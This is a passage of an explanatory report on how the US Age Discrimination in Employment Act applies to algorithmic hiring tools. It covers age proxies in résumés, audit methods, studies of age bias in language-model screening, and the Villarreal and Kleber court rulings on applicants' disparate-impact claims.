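# Age discrimination law and the auditing of algorithmic hiring systems

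## The age discrimination statute and the hiring software it now meets

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) is the United States federal law that protects employees and job applicants aged 40 or older from age discrimination. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it alongside Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not age.

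When Congress passed the ADEA, people read job applications. Software now does much of the reading. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 90% for the share of US employers that use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. A screening tool is a program that scores, ranks, filters or recommends applicants. Such a tool can put older people at a disadvantage even if it never receives a date of birth, because other data in an application, such as a graduation year, carry information about age. These data are called proxies. Whether older applicants can challenge a tool's rejections under existing law depends partly on the wording of the statute and partly on proof. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, so somebody has to test the tool to learn how it treats everyone else.

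### Whom the ADEA protects and whom it binds

The Act, reproduced in the EEOC's annotated *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967*, opens with Congress's reasons for passing it. Congress found that arbitrary age limits had become common practice and that long-term unemployment was higher among older workers than among younger ones.

The Act covers employers with 20 or more employees on each working day of at least 20 calendar weeks in the current or previous year. Smaller employers fall outside the federal law, though state law may cover them. State and local governments count as employers, and a separate section covers the federal government. Employment agencies of any size may not refuse to refer someone for a job because of age. The Act defines an agency as anyone who regularly undertakes, paid or unpaid, to find employees for an employer. Unions have similar duties in membership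 and referrals.

The statute does not name software vendors, but its definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one. A company whose product selects candidates also arguably procures employees, as an employment agency does. A central issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal suit by rejected applicants against a software vendor, is how broadly to read these terms.

### Intent and effect

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which an employer treats a person worse because of age. A recruiter commits it if she wants a young team and sets the software to hide everyone who graduated before 2000. Filtering by graduation year instead of age makes no difference, because she chose the year as a proxy for age.

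Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice is unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer cannot adequately justify it, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Suppose a company's software rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than a year, and nobody at the company considered age. If long spells of unemployment are more common among older applicants, as Congress found in 1967, the rule will still reject a larger share of them.

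Disparate impact theory comes from a Title VII case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* recounts how a power company required a high school diploma and aptitude tests for internal transfers, which kept most Black employees out of better positions, though that was not the requirements' purpose. The Supreme Court extended the theory to age in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but an employer is not liable if the impact is attributable to a reasonable factor other than age, a limit that EEOC (2012) restated when it revised its rules. That defence is easier to meet than business necessity, the test under Title VII. The plaintiffs in *Smith* were already employees, and whether applicants can bring the same claim depends on the wording of section 4(a)(2) of the ADEA, which courts have read in different ways.

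That disagreement matters a great deal for hiring software, because a rejected applicant can seldom show what anyone at the employer or the vendor intended. A law that prohibited only intentional discrimination would therefore not reach most screening tools.

### From a rejection to a lawsuit

Before suing, an applicant must file a charge, a formal complaint of discrimination, with the EEOC. She has 180 days from the unlawful practice to file, or up to 300 in a state that has its own age discrimination law and an authority to enforce it. The EEOC notifies the employer and tries to settle the matter by conciliation. Once 60 days have passed since she filed the charge, she may sue. According to the EEOC's *Filing a Lawsuit*, she does not need the "right to sue" notice that a Title VII claimant needs. Once the agency tells her that it has closed its investigation, she has 90 days to sue.

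The EEOC can also bring the case itself, which ends an applicant's right to bring her own, but it does this for only a small percentage of charges. According to the EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, the agency can issue binding regulations under the ADEA, whereas under Title VII it can do so only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The EEOC would therefore have the authority to try to spell out in regulations how age discrimination law applies to screening tools.

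The deadlines suit a person who knows what happened to her. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that some candidates do not know automated screening exists. For such a person, 180 days can pass before she has any reason to suspect that a program was involved.

Applicants can also sue together. The ADEA takes its enforcement procedure from the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal minimum-wage law, which allows collective actions, group lawsuits that each member must choose to join. An ordinary class action for damages includes its members unless they opt out, whereas the size of a collective depends on how many people hear about the case and return a form. A judge preliminarily certified a collective in *Mobley* in May 2025.

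A successful applicant can win the job, back pay (the wages she lost) and her legal fees. If the violation was wilful, the court adds "liquidated damages" equal to the back pay. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trans World Airlines v. Thurston* (1985) that an employer acts wilfully if it knows that the ADEA forbids its conduct or shows reckless disregard for whether it does. The case concerned whether captains disqualified because of their age could become flight engineers, as captains disqualified for other reasons could.

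Under EEOC guidance on remedies, a person who wins an age discrimination claim cannot recover punitive damages or compensatory damages, which cover things like mental anguish and the cost of a job search. Both are available for intentional discrimination based on race, sex or disability. *Equal Remedies Act of 2024 Fact Sheet* (House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, 2024) traces this difference to the age discrimination statute's borrowing from the Fair Labor Standards Act.

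In a hypothetical case, the job paid $60,000 a year, the applicant found other work at $45,000, and the case took two years. Her back pay would be $30,000, or $60,000 if doubled. A claimant who proves only disparate impact will presumably receive the lower sum in most cases, since the theory does not involve intent. Neither sum would cover much of an expert analysis of a vendor's data, which is much of why collective actions matter here.

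### What happens to an application

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) divides algorithmic hiring into four stages: sourcing, screening, selection, and the evaluation of current employees. Problems for applicants mostly arise between the advertisement and the recruiter's shortlist.

Hiring software first comes into play when job advertisements are delivered. The employer supplies a job description and, on many platforms, a description of the audience it wants. The platform adds its own data about users, and a program selects who will see the advertisement. Most people who aren't shown it never apply, so they don't appear in the employer's records.

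The employer may also search among its past applicants. Workday, which sells personnel software, describes its tool for this in *How to Use Fetch* (2025). When a vacancy opens, the tool compares the skills and experience in the job description with the profiles, latest résumés and past applications of people who applied to the company within up to the past three years. It gives the recruiter a fixed list of up to eight leads before candidates start to apply. Other sourcing tools search much more widely. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, audited several providers for *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) and found that some had scraped personal information and combined it with data from millions of profiles on job networking sites and social media.

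Applicants usually fill out a form. Some of its questions are knockout questions, which test for a job requirement; Fabris and colleagues give the example of a driving licence. The software passes or fails applicants by applying the employer's rule to their answers. It is the crudest software in the hiring pipeline and probably the easiest to check, because a person can read the rule.

In résumé matching, a program called a parser turns the résumé into structured data, and another program compares the data with the job description. Workday's HiredScore product outputs the result as a grade. Workday's *Concept* (2023) defines an A as a candidate who meets or exceeds the basic requirements and a D as one who does not meet them. Workday's release note *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026) announced that a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would check each qualification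 separately against the parsed résumé and assign the final grade, with a plain-language explanation for the recruiter. An auditor who examined the product in July 2026 would therefore have examined a different version from the one employers had in September.

Ranking orders applicants by their grades or by scores from another test. In HiredScore, the recruiter can sort the list so the best grades come first. The scores don't have to come from a résumé. The vendor pymetrics had applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client's role, it trained a model by comparing the game results of at least 50 people already in that role with random profiles from its database. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". In the pymetrics records that Bommasani and colleagues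 obtained, about 42% of applications received that result.

Human review comes last. The recruiter works from the ranked list, opens as many applications as she chooses, and produces a shortlist. It is uncertain how much recruiters review. Each position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average, and Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection because no staff could read so many. The ICO took evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. Those employers were British and had volunteered, so the finding is weak evidence of how common the practice is in the United States, but it does suggest that the claim "a human makes the final decision" is worth checking.

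One company rarely builds an entire hiring system. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe systems that employers assemble from several vendors' parsers, ranking algorithms and filtering thresholds. A parser that shows no bias by itself may still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. The employer has the legal duty but usually cannot inspect the vendor's algorithm, and the vendor sees little of how its product behaves at each customer.

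### Three ways to audit a screening tool

A bias audit tests whether a screening tool's results differ between demographic groups. People use the term for quite different exercises, and a clean result means something different in each.

An auditor with access to a live system's records can measure outcomes for real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues did this for pymetrics, using about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. They compared selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who pass a step. With all positions pooled, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants' applications and 58.3% of white applicants', a gap small enough to satisfy the usual rule of thumb on the impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by another's). But when positions were analyzed separately, 10.6% showed an adverse impact on Black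 applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all the applications that Black applicants submitted.

This is the most direct evidence of what a tool does to people, but it depends entirely on what the records contain. Only 40% of the pymetrics applicants reported their race. The study's summary of applicants covers gender, race and country but not age, so an older applicant could learn nothing from it about her age group.

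Test applications avoid that difficulty because the auditor invents the applicants and chooses their ages. The method is older than the hiring software. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites as a model the best-known experiment, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names. The white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than the African American ones. A later experiment with the same design sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms and varied, among other things, whether the applicant was over 40.

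Auditors can test hiring software without mailing applications to employers. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had three large language models rank invented candidates for job openings, a study that *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalyses. They built 39,814 pairings of a job description with a set of 80 equally qualified candidates who differed in race and gender, which gave roughly nine million data points. But invented applicants may not resemble real ones, and the model tested may not match the configuration an employer runs. Equal scores can also mislead, because a tool that can't judge candidates may treat every group alike for that reason alone. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of publicly available AI résumé evaluators, found that some had a limited ability to tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience.

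The remaining method is to examine documents and processes. The ICO's auditors reviewed policies, design documents and system specifications for its 2024 report, and interviewed technical and compliance staff. They found search functions that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and tools that inferred gender and ethnicity, sometimes from only a name. Counting outcomes might never have revealed the filters, but finding one in a specification does not show how many recruiters used it, or on whom.

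This work also shows which hiring decisions went unrecorded. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed vacancies through Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, from the employer's request to the shortlist. An analyst there chooses the keywords for each search, then reviews the candidates and selects the shortlist. The employer interviews the shortlisted candidates and makes the final decision. The agency documented neither the analyst's keywords nor the selections, and it had no access to the platform's matching and ranking logic, so nobody can establish why a particular person was left off the shortlist.

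## How hiring software can disfavour older applicants, and what tests have found

A recruiter can usually work out an applicant's age from the résumé, and a screening tool has the same information. How the tool uses it depends on the tool's design and configuration. Age can lead to rejection through simple rules that anyone could read, or through models whose developers could not easily explain a given score. The evidence on these models comes from experiments, whose results do not all agree.

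### Proxies for age in a résumé

Graduation year is the most exact proxy for age. Americans who go straight to college mostly finish at about 22, so a bachelor's degree dated 2000 suggests an applicant of about 48 in 2026. Researchers who test hiring software also rely on this. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave language models only the graduation date as a clue to an applicant's age. The estimate is too low for people who graduated later in life, so a woman who earned her degree at 40 would seem 18 years younger than she is.

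If an applicant leaves out the graduation year, job dates reveal age nearly as well. In *Detecting Soft Skills in ML Engineering Roles CVs* (2026), researchers used a language model to sort CVs by seniority, with five years of experience as the dividing line. When a CV did not state the years of experience, the model added up the length of each job from its start and end dates. The researchers did not ask it to estimate age, but a total of thirty years in work rules out almost everyone under 46.

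Employment gaps are a looser proxy for age, since younger people have them too. But careers advisers often tell older people to list only their last ten or fifteen years of work. A 58-year-old who does so and leaves in her 1990 degree now shows a blank of about twenty years, and a tool that marks down gaps will mark her down. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, an audit of CV screening by gender, ethnicity and origin, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) list career gaps among the indirect demographic signals in real CVs, and point out that even a name can convey age.

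Software skills also suggest an applicant's age. WordPerfect and Novell NetWare were ordinary requirements for office and network jobs in the early 1990s, so an applicant who lists them probably worked then. If older applicants list the newest tools less often, a program that rewards those tools will favour younger people, even where all the skills it rewards are useful in the job.

The email address is the weakest of these proxies for age and the hardest to justify using. An aol.com address suggests that the applicant came online in the 1990s, and no job requires one. A program that processes the full text of an application still receives the address, along with everything else at the top of the page.

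### Experience caps and the "overqualified" applicant

An employer can set a maximum as well as a minimum number of years of experience. If a knockout question rejects anyone with more than seven years of relevant experience, a person who entered the field at 22 passes the limit at 29. The rule therefore excludes nearly everyone over 40 except those who changed careers. An auditor who can see the employer's settings will find such a cap immediately.

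A language model can apply something like a cap even when nobody has written one. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, decides whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They chose eight prompts on which the model's answer varied from run to run, with an average of 46.3% in favour of an interview. For each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, they generated 500 reasoning texts, then restarted the model once from every sentence. They compared the chance of a "yes" just before and just after a sentence, averaged over groups of similar sentences.

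Sentences about seniority often lowered the chance of an interview. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered it by 2.7 percentage points on one résumé, "But 37 years is a lot" by 1.4 on another, and a remark that a candidate was a managing member and chief technology officer by 3.4. In one case the model supplied its own range, writing that mid-level typically means three to seven years, but that sentence raised the chance.

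Macar and colleagues conclude that sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among the most common of those pushing the model strongly towards rejection. But on four of the eight résumés, "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the chance of an interview by about a percentage point, perhaps because the model usually went on to decide that overqualification was no bar. All these effects are small, and the experiment varied the race and gender suggested by the candidate's name, not age. It shows that a long career can count as a possible fault in a model's decision, but not how often older applicants lose interviews as a result.

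### Learning from past hires and current staff

Many hiring models are trained on past applications, each labelled with its outcome, to predict the outcome of new ones. If the people who made the past decisions preferred younger applicants, the labels contain that preference and the model reproduces it. The best-known case concerns gender. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a club. Amazon's engineers neutralised that term and some others, but they could not be sure that the tool would not sort candidates by sex in some other way.

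Other vendors model the staff an employer already has. Pymetrics did this with games that measured processing speed, among other traits. Psychologists have long found that processing speed falls with age, on average, from early adulthood onwards. If the employees used to build a client's model were mostly in their twenties, speed might well set them apart, and the model would then score faster applicants higher whether or not the job called for quick reactions. A model built on employees mostly in their fifties could instead favour older applicants. The published figures leave out age, so nobody can tell from them which of these happened.

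### What language models associate with age

General-purpose language models learn associations from their training text. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examined the traits that appeared when three models wrote messages aimed at different groups. Mistral's model linked energy overwhelmingly with the youngest audience. GPT-4o associated competence most strongly with seniors, while Llama and Mistral associated it with people of working age. The common worry that language models equate age with decline is therefore true of some models on some traits, and an employer can't assume that one vendor's model behaves like another's.

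Some models lean the other way when researchers ask them directly. *BiasLab* (2026) had ten models respond to the statement that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and to the reverse statement. All ten strongly rejected the claim for younger workers. Their support for the opposite claim was much weaker than that rejection, but nine of the ten still leaned towards older workers overall, generally by small margins. The paper counts this as age bias too, because it treats any directional preference about a protected attribute as bias. These results are poor evidence of how models screen applicants, though, because developers have probably trained them to disown stereotypes, and a model that rejects a stereotype in general terms may still prefer the younger applicant's résumé.

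Age associations also interact with gender. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, published in *Nature*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, giving it only a job and a man's or a woman's name. The names matched closely in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggested. The women in the résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. Census data show no such difference between men and women at work. An applicant who lets a chatbot draft her résumé might therefore start with one that lists slightly less experience. Stanford's summary of the work (2025) adds that the researchers criticise companies for relying too heavily on simple filters to deal with such bias.

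### Why deleting the age field does not remove the signal

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that the Danish job board Jobindex stopped asking new users for their age and gender in September 2021 so that recruiters could not take either into account. It also removed names and photographs from search results. Not collecting age stops recruiters from filtering on it but has much less effect on a model, as a little algebra shows.

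Suppose a firm's recruiters used to score applicants on skill and then, consciously or not, took off half a point for every year of age above 30:

score = skill − 0.5 × (age − 30)

A developer trains a model on those scores. She deletes age and keeps the length of each applicant's career. If nearly everyone in the data started work at 22, age equals career length plus 22, and the same scores fit this formula:

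score = skill − 0.5 × (career length − 8)

The model that best predicts the recruiters' scores now subtracts half a point for each year of an applicant's career beyond the eighth. It treats a 50-year-old exactly as the recruiters did, even though it never received anyone's age. The penalty would be less regular in practice, because real data are noisier and people gain skill from working. But training still uses whatever predicts the old scores, and any field that tracks age will help predict them.

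Deleting career dates as well would break this link. Researchers have mostly studied only indirectly whether a model could then infer age from the remaining text. The closest result on résumés concerns seniority. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tested language models on real résumés mixed with deliberately difficult synthetic ones, and found that the models could infer a candidate's seniority accurately even when the résumé overstated it.

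*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimated people's ages from their online comments. The researchers trained a predictor using only a small sample of the numbers that make up a Qwen model's internal state after it has processed a person's comments. Across 300 commenters, its estimates were off by an average of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for a baseline that always guessed the median age. It came within five years for 47.7% of them, compared with 24.0% for the baseline. With an average error of that size, the predictor could put people near 40 on the wrong side of the legal line at that age, but it would seldom confuse a 28-year-old with a 58-year-old.

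Such guesses rest on stereotypes about how people of a given age write, so they fail when a writer does not fit the stereotype. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on passages written in a style not typical of the writer's age. The models misattributed the passages, and their confidence did not match their accuracy. An older applicant who writes like a young one might therefore escape notice, while a young applicant with a formal style might be taken for an older one, though neither outcome has much to do with the job.

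Experiments on ethnicity suggest that hiding an applicant's age would take extensive redaction. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that language models could still recover ethnicity from anonymised résumés in Singapore, mainly from the languages listed but also from interests. Thirty-two human annotators showed broadly the same pattern. The researchers note that removing such details could also remove information that a reviewer may legitimately want. The problem is worse for age, because employers have good reason to want to know what applicants have done and for how long.

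Deleting data on age or gender also makes a hiring system harder to check later. After September 2021 Jobindex recorded every new user's gender as "not provided", so researchers who wanted to study gender bias among its recruiters had to infer users' gender. Age is harder to infer from a name. An employer that holds no age data cannot easily find out whether its software rejects older people more often.

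### How human recruiters treat older applicants

Hiring software replaces or assists people, so its record needs to be compared with theirs. The standard study for this comparison is now dated. In *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, Neumark, Burn and Button (2019) reported an experiment from the mid-2010s, before employers used language models to screen applicants. They sent more than 40,000 invented applications to over 13,000 advertised jobs in twelve US cities. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 and applied for work as administrative assistants, retail salespeople, janitors and security guards. The year of high school graduation indicated their age.

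Earlier experiments had often given every applicant the same short work history, which left decades of the older applicants' lives unaccounted for. Neumark, Burn and Button gave some older applicants a history that matched their age and others the short one, to test whether the short histories affected the results. Among applicants for administrative jobs, women of about 30 received callbacks 14.4% of the time, compared with 10.3% for women of about 50 and 7.6% for women of about 65. The evidence of discrimination against older men was weaker and varied with the job.

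In a survey experiment in August and September 2025, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States. The participants made 22,195 choices about whom they would rather interview. Some pairs set a candidate of about 60 against one of about 32 with a similar number of years of relevant experience. If age made no difference, each would be chosen half the time. When the older candidate listed no AI skills, their predicted chance of an interview invitation was about 30% for graphic designers, 35% for office assistants and 38% for software engineers.

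Adding AI skills to the older candidate's CV closed much of the gap. An older software engineer with a company or university certificate in AI had a close to even chance of being chosen. Recruiters may treat age as a sign of outdated skills and revise their view when they see a recent one. If so, they may use an older applicant's skills section to judge both what the applicant can do and whether they have kept up. The older candidate still needed an extra qualification to have a similar chance. These choices were made in a survey rather than for a real vacancy, and people may choose differently when they have to work with the person they pick.

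### Testing language models on age

Most audits of language models in hiring have varied race and gender. The main recent exception is an audit by Bone and colleagues, which also varied age. They built job vacancies and candidate profiles for 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, drawing job titles, skills and degree subjects from large collections of real vacancies and online career profiles. Each test gave a model one vacancy and two profiles and required it to choose which candidate to call for an interview. The researchers varied only one of the two profiles, giving it a name that suggested a Black or white man or woman and a graduation date that implied an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58.

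Each model made 121,600 decisions, covering ten vacancies per occupation, eight versions of the altered profile and twenty runs of each. Bone and colleagues showed the altered profile first in half the runs, because models sometimes favour whichever candidate they read first. They used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, from companies including Nvidia, IBM, Google and Alibaba. They tested each one as a base model, trained only to predict text, and again after post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions. An employer would use the post-trained version.

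All ten post-trained models chose the older version of a profile less often than the younger one, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points after adjustment for how well each profile matched the vacancy. Post-training seems to be responsible for a good part of this gap. It shifted the models' choices against older applicants by an average of 3.6 points. Eight of the ten models shifted in that direction, while Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5 shifted slightly towards older applicants. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to 10 points. In AllenAI's Olmo 3, whose intermediate versions are public, the bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in picking well-matched candidates.

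That coincidence makes it harder to treat the bias as a defect that engineers can simply remove. Post-training made the models better at selecting applicants. How well the profiles matched the vacancy accounted for 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3% in the base models, while race, gender and age together accounted for only 1.6%.

Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. This happened to 20.1% of older profiles and 14.5% of younger ones. Comparing the shares not excluded gives an impact ratio of about 0.93, which would pass the usual four-fifths rule of thumb. The concern is that if many firms screen with models that share a bias, an applicant will face the same bias at each firm. Human employers differ a good deal in how much they discriminate, so a person rejected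 by one may do better at the next.

Guilbeault and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In the second half of their experiment, GPT-4o mini scored every résumé it had written from 1 to 100, including about 5,000 for which the researchers had supplied no name. Across 39,560 résumés, scores rose with the applicant's age (a correlation of 0.27), and they rose faster for men. After controlling for occupation and name, scores rose by about 0.04 points per year of age, or little more than one point over thirty years. Older men scored highest, while among the youngest applicants women scored above men.

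The two findings are compatible because the experiments changed different things. GPT-4o mini scored résumés it had written itself, and it presumably gave its older characters more experience, so their higher scores may reflect fuller careers. Bone and colleagues changed only the graduation date and kept the rest of the profile the same. A model could favour long experience and also favour the later graduate when two profiles are otherwise identical. The first effect might outweigh the second for an older applicant with a strong, relevant career, but an older career changer has little relevant experience to offset the date.

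Test results can also become outdated as models change. GPT-4o mini scored its résumés in June 2024. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models released over three years on 24,024 paired job postings each and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between model generations. It did not test age, but there is no reason to think that results on age stay valid for longer.

Results can also vary randomly between runs. Ul Haq and colleagues ran 572 unchanged CVs through each of four models seven times. With GPT-6.1 Sol, about 18% of the candidates on the average five-person shortlist dropped off it in any single run, and with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna nearly 30% did. Changing a candidate's ethnicity or gender moved people on and off the shortlist about as often as running the program again. An auditor who submits each CV only once could therefore mistake this variation for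 bias, or miss a real bias. Running each version 20 times, as Bone and colleagues did, is a reasonable guard against this. However, a model can be consistent without being accurate. Laya, another model in the test, gave identical scores every time but identified suitable candidates hardly better than chance.

A test's format can also mislead. *Beyond the Name* (Bone and colleagues, 2026) used 620 invented résumés and nine open-weight models to examine whether tests that force a choice between two candidates measure discrimination or side effects of the format, such as a tendency to pick whichever résumé comes first. The study balanced the order of the résumés and also had the models rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10.

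None of these experiments shows what happens to a real applicant. Bone and colleagues used short structured profiles instead of full résumés, covered only graduate occupations and chose models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They did not test the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Above all, a researcher who downloads a model tests only one component of the commercial tools that employers use. Ul Haq and colleagues included a commercial model, JEV, which returns probabilities directly instead of writing text. Its scores hardly changed between runs. The researchers found gender, ethnicity and origin gaps of at most 0.37 points out of 100, but they did not vary age.

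### The vendors' reply

Vendors answer the proxy argument by describing what their products take into account. Workday, for example, has publicly responded to the *Mobley* suit by saying that its technology uses only job qualifications and not protected characteristics such as age. This defence has some force, since a program that checks résumés for a nursing licence and two named software packages gives the same result to a 60-year-old and a 30-year-old who both have them. Vendors can also remove clues to age, such as graduation years and aol.com addresses, by giving a model only a list of skills.

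Software that uses only qualifications can still disfavour older applicants, because qualifications can correlate with age. Experience is measured in years, so a model that has learned to prefer three to seven years of it also screens out most people over 40. A list of skills can also hint at age, because it names old and new software. If the vendor tuned its model to agree with past recruiters, its weighting of qualifications reflects the judgement of people who, on the evidence of Stephany and colleagues, may choose the older of two similarly experienced candidates only about a third of the time.

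Anyone with access to the tool could also test this reply. A graduation date is almost never a job qualification, so if a tool uses only qualifications, moving the date back twenty years and leaving the rest of the résumé alone should not change the result. All ten post-trained models that Bone and colleagues tested failed this check, to very different degrees. Those models are not the vendors' products, and a vendor's tool might pass easily if its parser discards the date.

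If a hiring system passed, the next, harder step would be to lengthen the applicant's career, or replace a current software package with its predecessor, and measure how far the score falls. Some of that fall may be fair, since an employer may need the current package. Software tests can't settle the legal question of whether relying on such proxies for age can amount to intentional discrimination. But they can show how much of an older applicant's lower score comes from things the job requires, and a vendor could run them on its own product in an afternoon.

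## Whether rejected applicants can challenge neutral screening rules

Section 4(a)(1) of the ADEA makes it unlawful to refuse to hire a person because of age, so a rejected applicant can sue over intentional discrimination. Courts disagree about whether section 4(a)(2) also lets her sue over neutral rules that reject older people more often. If a vendor's tests showed that its tool marks down long careers, whether she could use that result in a federal lawsuit would depend on how the court read section 4(a)(2).

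### A sentence borrowed from Title VII

Section 4(a)(2) forbids an employer "to limit, segregate, or classify his employees in any way" that would "deprive or tend to deprive any individual of employment opportunities" or otherwise harm "his status as an employee". In either case, the harm must be "because of such individual's age". The dispute is over whether "any individual" means anyone, including an outside applicant, or only a person who already works for the employer.

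Congress copied the ADEA's sentence from Title VII, changing only the grounds of discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), four years after the ADEA became law, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Title VII sentence forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless business necessity justifies them. In 1972 Congress added a reference to "applicants for employment" to the Title VII sentence but not to the ADEA's, which still lacks one.

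In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), five Supreme Court justices agreed that section 4(a)(2) of the ADEA allows disparate-impact claims, a question the Court had not decided before. Police officers in Jackson, Mississippi, had challenged a pay plan that gave bigger raises to junior colleagues. Four of the five justices relied on the text, read in light of *Griggs*. The fifth, Antonin Scalia, agreed with their reasoning but rested his vote on deference to the EEOC, which had long read the law that way. Justices O'Connor, Kennedy and Thomas would have allowed no disparate-impact claims. Because the officers already had jobs, the Court did not need to decide whether applicants could bring such claims, and Scalia expressly took no view on that question.

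### Two applicants who lost

Richard Villarreal was 49 when he applied to R.J. Reynolds Tobacco for a sales job. Reynolds used a contractor, Pinstripe, to screen applicants. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co*, Pinstripe's instructions were to look for someone two to three years out of college who would adapt easily to change, and to avoid people with eight to ten years in sales. Pinstripe removed Villarreal's application. He never asked what had happened to it, and according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, he found out only when lawyers contacted him more than two years later.

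His case went to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. According to Hunton's *11th Circs Stance On Disparate Impact For Job Applicants*, a panel of the court found section 4(a)(2) unclear on applicants in 2015 and deferred to the EEOC, which reads it as covering them. The full court reheard the case and ruled against Villarreal 8 to 3 in October 2016. Judge William Pryor wrote for the majority that the section "does not cover applicants for employment" (quoted in ABA Journal's *Older job applicants can't assert disparate impact in age-bias suits*). Judge Robin Rosenbaum agreed, writing that she had "examined and reexamined" the words for ambiguity and found none (quoted in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *College Campus Job Recruiting and Age Discrimination*).

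In the other case, Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, applied in March 2014 for a senior post in the legal department of CareFusion, a medical technology company. The job description asked for at least three and no more than seven years of relevant legal experience. Kleber had more, and CareFusion hired a 29-year-old whose experience was within that range. Kleber sued for both disparate impact and intentional discrimination. He quickly lost the disparate-impact claim and gave up the other so that he could appeal. A panel of the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, sided with him in 2018, but the full court reversed that decision by 8 to 4 in *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp* (2019). The majority included Amy Coney Barrett, now a Supreme Court justice.

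An employer could easily enter either company's rule into hiring software. CareFusion's cap would work as a knockout question, and Pinstripe screened applicants by hand in roughly the way a screening vendor's program does now.

### The argument that only employees can sue

Judge Michael Scudder, writing for the majority in *Kleber*, relied most on the words "or otherwise". He read them to mean that depriving people of opportunities is one way of harming their status as employees, so the victim must already have that status, which an applicant does not. The pronoun in "his status as an employee" refers back to "any individual", which supports the same reading. Scudder granted that "any individual" would include applicants if the phrase stood alone, but he thought the surrounding words limited it to employees.

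He then set section 4(a)(2) beside its neighbours. Congress had mentioned hiring or applicants in several of them:

| Provision | Whom or what it governs | Words that reach applicants |
|---|---|---|
| ADEA section 4(a)(1) | Employers' intentional discrimination | "to fail or refuse to hire" |
| ADEA section 4(a)(2) | Employers' classification of employees | None, unless "any individual" does so |
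| ADEA section 4(c)(2) | Unions | "as an employee or as an applicant for employment" |
| ADEA section 4(d) | Retaliation | "employees or applicants for employment" |
| Title VII section 703(a)(2), since 1972 | Employers' classification of employees | "applicants for employment" |

When Congress words similar provisions differently, courts presume that it meant something by the difference. The union provision is the majority's best example, because it matches section 4(a)(2) almost word for word until the closing phrase, where Congress added a reference to applicants.

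Scudder also relied on the 1972 amendment to Title VII, which added applicants. He reasoned that Congress would not have needed to add them if the original sentence had always covered them, and that judges should not assume Congress passes amendments without a purpose. He drew on *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), in which the Supreme Court gave weight to Congress's choice to amend Title VII without making the same change to the ADEA. When Congress extended the ADEA to federal employment in 1974, it named both employees and applicants, which showed that it could write applicants into the Act.

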